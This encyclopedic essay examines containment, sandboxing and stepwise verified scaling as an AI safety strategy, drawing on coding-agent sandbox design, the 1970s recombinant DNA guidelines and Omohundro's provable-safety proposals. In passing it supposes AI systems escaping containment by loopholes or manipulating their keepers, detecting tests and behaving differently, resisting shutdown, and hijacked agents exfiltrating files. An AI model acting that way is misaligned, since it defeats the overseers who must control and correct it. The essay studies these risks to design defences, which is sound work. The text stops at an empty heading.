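# Sandboxing and incremental safeguards as a strategy for safe AI development

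## What the strategy claims

Sandboxing with incremental safeguards is an approach to AI safety in which developers limit what an AI system can affect, watch how it behaves inside those limits, and then extend its abilities or its access a little at a time. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Running untrusted software in one is recommended practice in computer security, and *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for AI coding tools, puts AI agents in the same untrusted class. Containment is the wider term. It covers all the technical and organisational limits that keep an AI system's effects inside a chosen boundary, so a rule about which employees may talk to the system belongs to containment as much as a software barrier does. (A "regulatory sandbox" is a supervised legal trial and a separate matter: under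 the EU AI Act's *Chapter VI*, a public authority lets a company develop and test an AI system for a limited time according to an agreed plan.)

The strategy responds to limited knowledge of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. Developers cannot yet examine a powerful model and certify that it will produce only safe outputs. Some researchers conclude that a mathematical account of safe agents must come before powerful systems, a position called the theory-first strategy. The incremental strategy starts with existing systems. Developers build under containment and correct errors as they appear. They increase a system's capability or access in limited safety steps, and allow each step only after the system has passed a stated check.

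### The argument in four premises

A post of February 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum for AI safety and related subjects, puts the view plainly. Its title is a question, *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, and its central claim is that "even partial containment buys time, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic". The poster thinks that alignment could take decades at current levels of investment, and wants containment to come first while alignment research carries on beside it. The post reports no experiment and ends by asking readers to find the mistake. It also has little to say about advancing in small steps, a part of the argument that AI companies have developed in their own statements. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

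1. A theory of alignment good enough to rely on may not arrive before powerful systems do.
2. Containment that works only in part still reduces harm, while alignment that works only in part may not.
3. When developers move in small steps, failures stay visible and developers can reverse them.
4. Developers can check each step before they take the next.

If all four hold, developers do better to contain systems now and advance by checked steps than to wait for a finished theory.

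The clearest support for the premise about time comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two kinds of method. Some could offer "more robust, general theoretical guarantees", but researchers may not finish them soon enough. Others are "more ad hoc, empirical, and ready sooner, but with rough edges". The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on protections that engineers could add quickly to the way companies train models today. They also recommend investing in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, as a longer-term bet.

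So the premise is a forecast about which will come first, and nobody can confirm it until one of them arrives. It also assumes that companies will keep building in the meantime. Someone who thinks they should stop until the theory is ready can accept the forecast and still reject the strategy.

Engineers can test whether partial containment prevents some harm by trying it against particular kinds of failure, but the claim that a nearly aligned system could be catastrophic is a judgement about risk. The fear is that a system with slightly wrong goals and free access to the world would pursue the wrong part of its goals with all its ability. The poster expects the objection that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, would always escape eventually by finding a loophole or manipulating its keepers. In response, the poster proposes that overseers train to resist persuasion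 and work in shifts, and that nobody who talks to the system have the power to release it. The poster also rejects the comparison with a chess game against a far stronger player, because humans set up the board and can give themselves a king and three rooks against a lone king.

The comparison with chess proves less than it seems to, because both chess players can see every piece, whereas the usual worry about a very capable system is that it will find an action its developers did not know was possible. The weaker claim, that an imperfect boundary gains time, still holds, but only if people do not treat the boundary as a reason to build something more dangerous behind it.

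The poster also concedes that containment makes AI less useful and that companies may therefore avoid it, but argues that a system confined to text and images could still contribute a great deal to drug development, materials science and mathematics, and that governments will have to regulate the companies anyway. The strategy therefore depends partly on regulation that its supporters do not control.

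The claim that failures stay visible and reversible depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025, describes how the company's view of that progress changed. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive suddenly. On that view, today's systems teach developers little about AGI, so developers should treat them with more caution than their power warrants. The company gives its initial decision not to release GPT-2, an early language model, as an example. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe, and it describes its method as "taking incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously".

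Shah and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that general capabilities will not jump far when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. They call this empirical claim approximate continuity and support it with evidence from past AI progress. But it doesn't limit how fast capabilities can improve over calendar time. If AI systems come to do much of AI research, progress could remain continuous relative to its inputs and still leave developers very little time to notice a problem and respond.

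For most technologies, Shah and colleagues accept a policy of releasing in stages, observing what goes wrong and then fixing it. They reject that policy for severe harm, meaning an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity, because nobody can learn from such an accident afterwards. Their example is the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis, since no smaller trial would have settled the question. The incremental strategy therefore needs containment to keep each failure small enough to survive. Where no containment could do this, the argument supports calculating the risk in advance instead of proceeding in small steps.

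It is an empirical question whether developers can check one step before taking the next, and the answer may differ from check to check. Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable after a check is passed requires judgement.

### Containment by layers: a coding agent

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that reads, writes and runs software for a programmer. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug in a billing program and then goes to lunch.

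The first safeguard is restricted permissions, which let the agent read and change the billing program's files but nothing else on the machine, and keep the programmer's passwords out of its reach. The whole arrangement runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. If the agent damages the virtual machine, the programmer discards it and starts another. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it compares. A network boundary then limits which outside computers the agent can contact, if any, for example to a short list of approved addresses. The last safeguard is human approval. When the repair requires something beyond these limits, such as editing a file in another folder, the agent must wait for the programmer's consent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals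 & security* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, with network access off by default and a separate policy for when the agent must ask for approval.

These layers are not interchangeable. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox must limit both file and network access because an agent under an attacker's influence could send private files out if only the file limits existed, and could escape the sandbox if only the network limits existed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a more general condition, that a sandbox is effective only if every relevant effect passes through it. A sandbox that governs the commands an agent types, but not the other tools it uses to edit files, leaves those edits uncontrolled.

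Human approval may be among the weakest layers, even though it looks like the most trustworthy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The high approval rate suggests that users examined few requests closely, but it does not prove carelessness, because most requests may have been harmless. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could not reach anything important. That figure does not measure harm avoided, though fewer requests give the programmer a better chance of reading the ones that remain.

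Anthropic concludes from this experience that risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and supervision make failure less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain ability and access. Containment can cap that damage. The company adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. A boundary that held for one model may therefore not hold for its successor, so developers need to reassess both the containment and the model each time capability increases.

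Defence in depth is the engineering practice of using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. OpenAI borrows the idea from aerospace and nuclear power, and describes layers that would all have to fail before an incident could occur. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. If three layers each miss one harmful action in ten, and their misses are independent, the chance that a harmful action gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If one shared weakness causes all three to miss the same actions, the chance stays at one in ten, and the extra layers add expense and reassurance without reducing the risk.

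Layers can also make failures harder to see, although the strategy assumes that failures stay visible. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, credits sandboxes with making failures diagnosable and rollbacks feasible. But with a different product, Anthropic found that the virtual machine containing the agent also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. To keep failures visible, engineers have to record what happens inside a sandbox and pass the records out.

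A sandbox protects only the people who turn it on. The market for agent sandboxes has grown quickly, but *SideKernel* suggests, partly on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents don't use one.

### Small steps and checks that can fail

A step is small when it adds little new capability or little new access. For the coding agent, going from reading files to editing them in one folder is a small step, as is gaining access to one approved address when it had no network access before. Going from either of these to unrestricted use of the machine and the internet is a large step. As an extreme case of a large step in capability, Shah and colleagues describe a single jump from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, which they say would very probably bring a major unforeseen problem. Developers also have a practical reason not to raise capability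 and access together, because if something then goes wrong, they cannot easily tell which change caused it or which to reverse.

Small steps help most when they are easy to reverse. OpenAI advises Codex users to save versions of their work often so that they can undo the agent's changes in small increments. A public release can be harder to reverse, because a company can withdraw a model from its own service but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A public release can therefore be a large step even when the model is only slightly better than the last one.

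A step is verifiable when the system must first pass a check it could fail, and the developer has said beforehand what will happen if it fails. "We will review the agent's behaviour before giving it network access" does not qualify, because no result of the review would rule out access. In a stricter version, the developer might have the agent attempt 500 tasks in a sandbox and withhold network access if it tries to exceed its limits without approval in more than two of them. These numbers are illustrative, but whoever chooses the actual ones has to do so before seeing the results.

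Google DeepMind's plan sets out a practical version of this strategy. Developers define the level of ability at which a model could help someone cause severe harm, tie that level to a score on a set of test tasks, and prepare protections based on when they expect a model to reach it. A red team, a group assigned to defeat the protections, then tests them. Shah and colleagues recommend giving this team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a company's testers can. Developers can use the results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

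A check also has to resemble the use it permits. In a July 2026 post on models that work unsupervised for long stretches, OpenAI reports that tests are most useful when their tasks match real ones in kind and length. The company built new tests from failures it had already observed, and found that better results on them went with safer behaviour in deployment. This supports learning step by step, but it is a problem for the claim that developers can check each step before taking it, because those failures had to happen before anyone knew to test for them.

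Under the incremental strategy as defined here, a system must pass its tests before its limits are loosened. An inconclusive test counts as one it has not passed, and the limits stay as they are. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's March 2025 statement soon after it was published, saying that it leaned towards releasing models unless incontrovertible evidence showed an immediate danger. A company that followed that rule would not be following the incremental strategy, however small its steps.

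## How recombinant DNA research relaxed its containment rules, 1974–1982

The incremental strategy has a precedent in biology. Between 1974 and 1982, recombinant DNA researchers halted some experiments, agreed on containment rules, resumed work under them, and then dropped most of the rules as the danger came to seem smaller.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different sources. In a typical experiment, the scientist cuts a piece of DNA out of one organism and splices it into a vector, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The scientist then puts the vector into a host bacterium, and each time the bacterium divides, both daughter cells receive a copy of the foreign DNA. The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*. That choice worried people because other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria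 that cause disease.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

The controversy began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. That June, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack feared that the virus's tumour genes might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

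Two years later, other researchers put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli* and showed that they worked there. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. His committee replied in a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee asked scientists to weigh experiments with ordinary animal DNA carefully, but did not ask them to stop.

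The signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium.

Seven months later, in February 1975, about 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the research. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because nobody could yet estimate the risks well, they wanted protection to be strictest at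 the beginning and to change as knowledge improved. They still considered a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, too dangerous for any containment then available.

Scientists at the conference also proposed breeding host bacteria and vectors that could not live outside a laboratory, so that an accidental escape would usually have no effect. Berg and colleagues expected this to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but they insisted that researchers test the weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

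### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed rules, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, announced on 23 June 1976. The rules gave each permitted experiment two ratings, as Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

The physical rating ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. At P2, scientists used safety cabinets for work likely to spray droplets into the air. At P3, the whole laboratory drew air inwards so that organisms would not drift out. A P4 laboratory was an isolated facility with airlocks, where scientists handled organisms through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets and showered on the way out.

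The biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard K-12 strain with approved vectors. An EK2 system used bacteria or vectors that researchers had weakened further, for instance by making the bacteria depend on nutrients scarce in nature, until on average only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm that result. NIH had to certify every EK2 and EK3 system using laboratory data. The guidelines always required both physical and biological containment, a form of defence in depth.

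A scientist studying a bird gene might begin with a "shotgun" experiment, breaking up all of the bird's DNA and putting the mixed fragments into bacteria. Nobody knew what every fragment did, so this experiment required P3 and EK2. If she first purified the gene to at least 99% and showed that no harmful genes were present, she could lower either rating by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she instead ran the shotgun experiment, isolated one line of bacteria from it and showed by rigorous analysis that its bird DNA was harmless, she could continue at P2 and EK1.

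These fully qualified as safety steps because scientists knew beforehand which evidence would permit less containment. A strain could also fail to meet the EK2 threshold.

For the most worrying material, the rules came close to a ban. Shotgun experiments with DNA from adult primates and work with DNA from animal viruses required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification, so the only option was P4 with EK2, and few institutions had a P4 laboratory. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments, such as copying the gene for botulinum toxin. Singer explains that P4 and strong biological containment might well have held the resulting organisms, but the harm would have been too great if they had not.

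### The polyoma experiments

NIH needed evidence about whether a bacterium carrying viral DNA could make an animal ill. In 1976 its virologists planned a test with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in young laboratory rodents. They would put its DNA into *E. coli* and see whether the bacteria could infect animals or give them tumours. Polyoma suited the test because researchers could check mice for infection and the virus did not appear to infect people. Berg's committee had asked scientists to postpone experiments of this kind, and the 1976 guidelines restricted them to the highest levels of containment.

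To interpret the result, the researchers had to know how infectious polyoma DNA was outside a bacterium. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, measured this by injecting the bare DNA into some mice and feeding it to others. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at starting an infection, but it was still infectious at an average dose of between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

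These figures were reassuring about the accident people feared most, a laboratory worker swallowing some of the material, but less so about injection, for example through a needle wound. Tests with bare DNA could not settle the main question, because a living bacterium might protect the viral DNA in the gut and make more of it.

The experiments with living bacteria are more contentious. At a 1979 press conference, NIH presented the results as evidence that the research was safe. An opinion column in the environmental magazine Grist describes a very different account by Susan Wright, a University of Michigan historian of science who found a transcript of the 1976 planning meeting. According to the column, the virologists chose weakened bacteria although they recognised a hardier strain would make a better scientific test, and one of them called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular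 biology". The column also reports that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours.

The column is one-sided and accuses the scientists of lying. The choice of strain is easier to defend than the column suggests. The guidelines required weakened bacteria for work with animal viruses, so a test with those bacteria examined the practice NIH allowed. The test could not show that the same DNA would be harmless in a hardier microbe. Still, if the transcript is accurate, people who wanted fewer restrictions designed a test with its political effect in mind. An AI company faces the same temptation when it tests its own model before a release.

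### How the rules came down

The polyoma work probably mattered less to the relaxation than its fame suggests. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) credits NIH's risk experiments only "in part" for the changes. Israel and colleagues published their measurements in March 1979, three months after NIH had issued its first major revision. NIH proposed a general programme of risk assessment only that April. Officials may have known some results earlier, but an expert workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 had already supplied much of the case for change. Its participants agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

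Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives the dates of the main changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemptions for those with the least estimated hazard, and a procedure for future revisions |
| 29 January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many scientists now had to notify only a local committee |
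| 21 November 1980 | Lower physical containment for additional hosts and further changes to notification |
| 1 July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| 21 April 1982 | A general revision, with the guidelines still binding on institutions that received NIH funds |

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption freed most of the field from the guidelines five years after they began. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with a colleague in 1981 that the remaining rules become voluntary. NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory.

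These larger changes fit the definition of a safety step less well than the bird experiment does, because nobody had said in 1976 that a particular result would bring K-12 down a level or exempt it. Experts reviewed what they had learned, the public commented and a committee voted. This process left more room for judgement, and for the decision-makers' own interests to influence the result.

### What the caution cost

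The moratorium lasted six months by Fredrickson's account, and the National Library of Medicine concludes that it slowed progress only briefly. But the most restricted experiments were delayed much longer. A biologist who in July 1974 wanted to put an animal virus's whole genome into bacteria had to wait for Asilomar, then for a weakened host that could pass the tests, and after June 1976 also for access to a P4 laboratory.

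Loosening the rules also took time. The December 1978 revision came eighteen months after the Falmouth workshop. In between, NIH published two drafts, held public meetings, and mailed the 136-page second draft to more than 2,500 people.

The scientists' openness about the risks also brought political trouble. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, none of which became law. Fredrickson describes half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" and argues that scientists had risked their own freedom by voluntarily restricting themselves.

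Despite the restrictions, researchers had used bacteria to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon by the early 1980s.

### Objections to the success story

Some critics object that the scientists were setting rules for their own research. Researchers ran the Asilomar conference, and NIH's advisory committee originally consisted of 14 scientists. NIH added two lay members in 1976 and expanded the committee to 25 voting members in the 1978 revision, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. The strongest evidence against the objection comes from Cambridge, where the city appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with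 a few extra restrictions. The board members had no careers at stake and reached much the same view as the scientists, although they started from the scientists' own rules.

Another objection is that the danger was never real. Johnson reports that many people had come to think the early estimates of the danger were exaggerated, and that by 1978 the original guidelines had proved unnecessarily restrictive. Talbot writes that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories over more than ten years, and no one had demonstrated an actual hazard.

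That record does not show that containment prevented a disaster, because harmless organisms would have produced the same result without any rules. Harmlessness is the likelier explanation, at least for K-12, since no harm appeared even after the rules were relaxed and scientists worked with less protection. But the people who chose caution in 1974 did not have this evidence, and much of it came from experiments they allowed to proceed under containment. The case therefore supports the strategy as a way to learn under uncertainty, but offers little evidence about how well containment works against something dangerous.

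### How far the comparison with AI holds

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. The biosafety levels are a four-step scale for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and are closely related to P1 to P4. Both the AI and biosafety levels require stronger safeguards where the estimated danger is greater.

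The biologists, however, were loosening their containment rules, while AI developers expect to need stricter safeguards over time. K-12 was much the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so five years of results together supported relaxing the rules. Limits that held for one AI model may not hold for its successor, so a good record does not accumulate across models in the same way.

A bacterium also cannot recognise a test, so if one in 100 million survives under realistic conditions in a laboratory, researchers can expect a similar survival rate after an accident under the same conditions. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

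Weakened bacteria have no close equivalent in AI either. An EK2 strain could barely survive outside the laboratory but could still copy DNA, which was all researchers needed. An AI agent, however, loses much of its usefulness when it is cut off from the outside world.

NIH also paid for most American recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Private firms were outside that system and complied voluntarily. Private firms do most frontier AI development, and no public body can enforce rules on the leading companies by withdrawing their funding, so the part of the precedent that depended on public funding does not apply to them.

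The main revisions between 1978 and 1982 all loosened the rules, as most researchers wanted. NIH never had to find out whether it could reimpose restrictions after laboratories had come to rely on working without them. An AI developer would have to tighten its rules in this way if a new model turned out to be more dangerous than the last.

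## Omohundro's plan to prove safety one step at a time

AI developers keep replacing their models, so they cannot build up a long safety record as biologists did with E. coli K-12. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has proposed that developers instead prove mathematically, before anyone runs a new system, that it cannot break certain limits.

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) named his plan after the wooden forms used to build stone arches. A half-built arch is unstable, so ancient builders laid the stones over a form and removed it once the arch could stand alone. AI presents a similar difficulty because people will probably need powerful AI systems to design protection against dangerous ones, and those systems may be dangerous themselves. Omohundro therefore proposes a sequence of systems, starting with highly constrained ones that their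 builders could prove safe. These would help build more powerful and less limited successors, partly by modelling human values and governance and partly by working out the successors' safety proofs.

The comparison to building an arch makes the plan look slightly better than it is. A mason knows what the finished arch will look like before laying the first stone, but the builders in Omohundro's plan have no design for the final system and expect the early systems to help them create one.

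### Four limits that engineers can state exactly

Omohundro's companion piece, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), names four limits for the early systems. A system may run only on specified hardware, which engineers can check against a list of permitted machines. It may use only specified resources, which can be checked by comparing two numbers. It must also shut down reliably in specified conditions. For this limit, engineers have to define which signal counts and how long the system has to stop, then show that every path through the program from that signal ends in a halt.

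The last limit is that the system may improve itself only in ways that keep the other limits in place. It is the hardest to state because it concerns programs nobody has written yet. Engineers can enforce it without predicting those programs, for instance by requiring each new version to come with a proof that it obeys the same limits.

To formalize "be beneficial," engineers would have to define a benefit, decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and predict the effects of each action in a world they do not control. The four limits are easier to formalize because they mostly concern the computer and the program, which engineers designed and can describe exactly.

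Omohundro chose these limits because he expects a capable system with almost any goal to find reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Those tendencies can do much less harm if the system cannot gain resources. As a fallback, he suggests that the system shut itself down if any measurement of its surroundings leaves a narrow permitted range.

Omohundro (2015) wants proof of safety, not just good behaviour, because builders must have grounds for confidence before they deploy anything. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, he gives the example of an AI system that learns human morality through reinforcement learning. It might be safe, he writes, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure enough to release it responsibly.

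### Proving a memory limit

Suppose an AI system works on chemistry problems on a single computer and may use at most 1,000 units of memory. The system cannot take memory for itself. It has to ask a small control program, which keeps a count, u, of the units in use. The count starts at 0, and only three kinds of step can occur:

- The system requests k units, where k is zero or more. If u + k is at most 1,000, the control program grants the request and u becomes u + k. Otherwise it refuses, and u stays the same.
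- The system returns k units, where k is between zero and u, and u becomes u − k.
- The system computes with the memory it already has, and u stays the same.

The builders want to prove that 0 ≤ u ≤ 1,000 in every state the program can reach. They cannot test every possible run, because the system may make requests in any order for as long as it operates. They can instead use induction, which requires proving that the property holds at the start and that if it holds before a step, it also holds after. The first claim is true because u starts at 0.

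Each kind of step needs a short argument. After a granted request, the count is u + k, which the control program has checked does not exceed 1,000. It cannot be negative because neither u nor k is. Refused requests and computing leave the count unchanged. When the system returns memory, the count falls, but not below zero, because k is no larger than u. Every step therefore preserves the property, so it holds after any number of steps.

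A proof checker is a program that accepts such an argument only if each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It does not run the AI system or judge its intentions. The same proof applies however intelligent the system is.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly made the control program compare u, rather than u + k, with 1,000. With 900 units in use, the program would grant a request for 200, and the count would reach 1,100. No valid proof could show that granted requests keep the count within the limit, so the checker would reject any proof the programmer offered. Testing would miss the mistake if no test came near the limit.

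### What the proof leaves untested

The theorem is about u, a number in a description of the computer. It applies to the real computer only if that description is accurate, which the proof checker cannot verify.

One assumption is that the hardware works. A cosmic ray can change a stored bit and so change the count. Omohundro accepts that engineers can constrain physical machines only with some probability, and points to redundancy as a way to raise it. The Univac I, an early computer built with unreliable vacuum tubes, did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. Another assumption is that the compiler translates source code into machine instructions correctly. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a corrupted compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code was faultless. Omohundro proposes building trust from the bottom up, starting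 with a proof checker short enough for people to inspect by hand.

The proof also assumes that the system can get memory only through the control program, which is the condition every sandbox has to meet. It does not cover anything outside the computer. If an employee lends the system a second machine, the theorem still holds because u never exceeds 1,000, but the limit no longer serves its purpose.

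Omohundro writes that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on." He thinks errors in the model matter most when a system has a motive to break its limits, because it would then look for situations that the model describes wrongly. This problem is familiar to cryptographers. Shortly before he wrote, researchers had recovered a secret key from a supposedly isolated virtual machine.

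Omohundro asks the builders to give the system goals that make it prefer to stay within its limits, and also to prove that it will. The preference alone would not be enough, because a system with the goal of using no more than 1,000 units might count them differently from its builders. Relying on the system's goals is a large concession, because much of the appeal of proof is that it works whatever those goals are. Omohundro's version still needs some alignment to keep the system from searching for situations the proof does not cover.

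### From one computer to the wider world

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from a single computer to society's infrastructure. They propose that powerful software carry a proof that it will satisfy a stated specification, and that powerful hardware run only software with such a proof. A drone or a DNA synthesiser would check for a valid proof before it acted. AI systems could write the software and the proof, but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specification.

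The arrangement relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that a checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of code. People could therefore use a proof from an AI system they did not trust.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover useful methods and other tools to turn these into ordinary software. This software would be deployed instead of the networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They admit that an AI system might have to be AGI before it could put all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, will offer another way to extract the methods.

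Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Their argument starts from logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a formal theory has a proof. They reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a powerful enough adversary may find out how. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists. The proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so engineers who fail to find one have not shown that their system is unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro make a better case that people without a proof must rely on evidence, which a clever adversary could manipulate.

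*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalized the approach. Tegmark and Omohundro were among its 17 authors. The paper calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, including what its builders are uncertain about. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Others can check this evidence, which might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

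In the memory example, the list of possible steps is the world model, 0 ≤ u ≤ 1,000 is the specification, and the proof checker is the verifier. For a self-driving car, each part is much larger. The specification contains rules about lawful driving and avoiding collisions. The world model has to include the car's other components, the weather, the road and the behaviour of other road users, and engineers would have to learn some of it from data. Because the model will sometimes be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors in the car to check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over and enforces a smaller set of safety rules.

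They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Ordinary testing and automated red-teaming fall well below that. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but people were already building bridges before that better theory existed.

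Specifications become much harder to write as a system's uses widen. Suppose a company wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler substitute may work until a capable system optimises for it and finds advice that meets the substitute specification but still does harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with easier targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee would be valuable, but it would not cover a dangerous organism that nobody had thought to list.

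### Proofs about a model of the world

Critics object that such a proof covers only a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a strong version of this objection, which holds that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

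The worry about physics is easier to answer, because current theories are extremely accurate within a known range of conditions and a specification can require the system to stay inside that range. But Dalrymple and colleagues agree that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

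They reply to the objection about complexity that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 steps and about 37% for 10,000, which a system taking one step per second would complete in under three hours. A useful guarantee for a system that runs for months therefore requires a very small ε and evidence to justify it. Justifying it is harder if, as Omohundro warns, the system searches for the model's errors, because it will then meet them more often than past data suggest.

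Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to take control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. That may be true, but the model could exist only inside the AI system, in a form no human can audit. They acknowledge that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to AGI and would probably not be interpretable. They propose that the world model allow a range of human behaviour and that the verifier check safety against all of it. However, allowing more behaviour makes the system less useful, because fewer actions can be proved safe. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might not be able to drive at all.

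Their most persuasive reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then dispute and measure those assumptions, and monitor them while the system runs. This supports formal modelling as a good way to organise what people believe about a system, but it does not justify calling the result a guarantee in an open-ended setting.

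### How much theory each step needs

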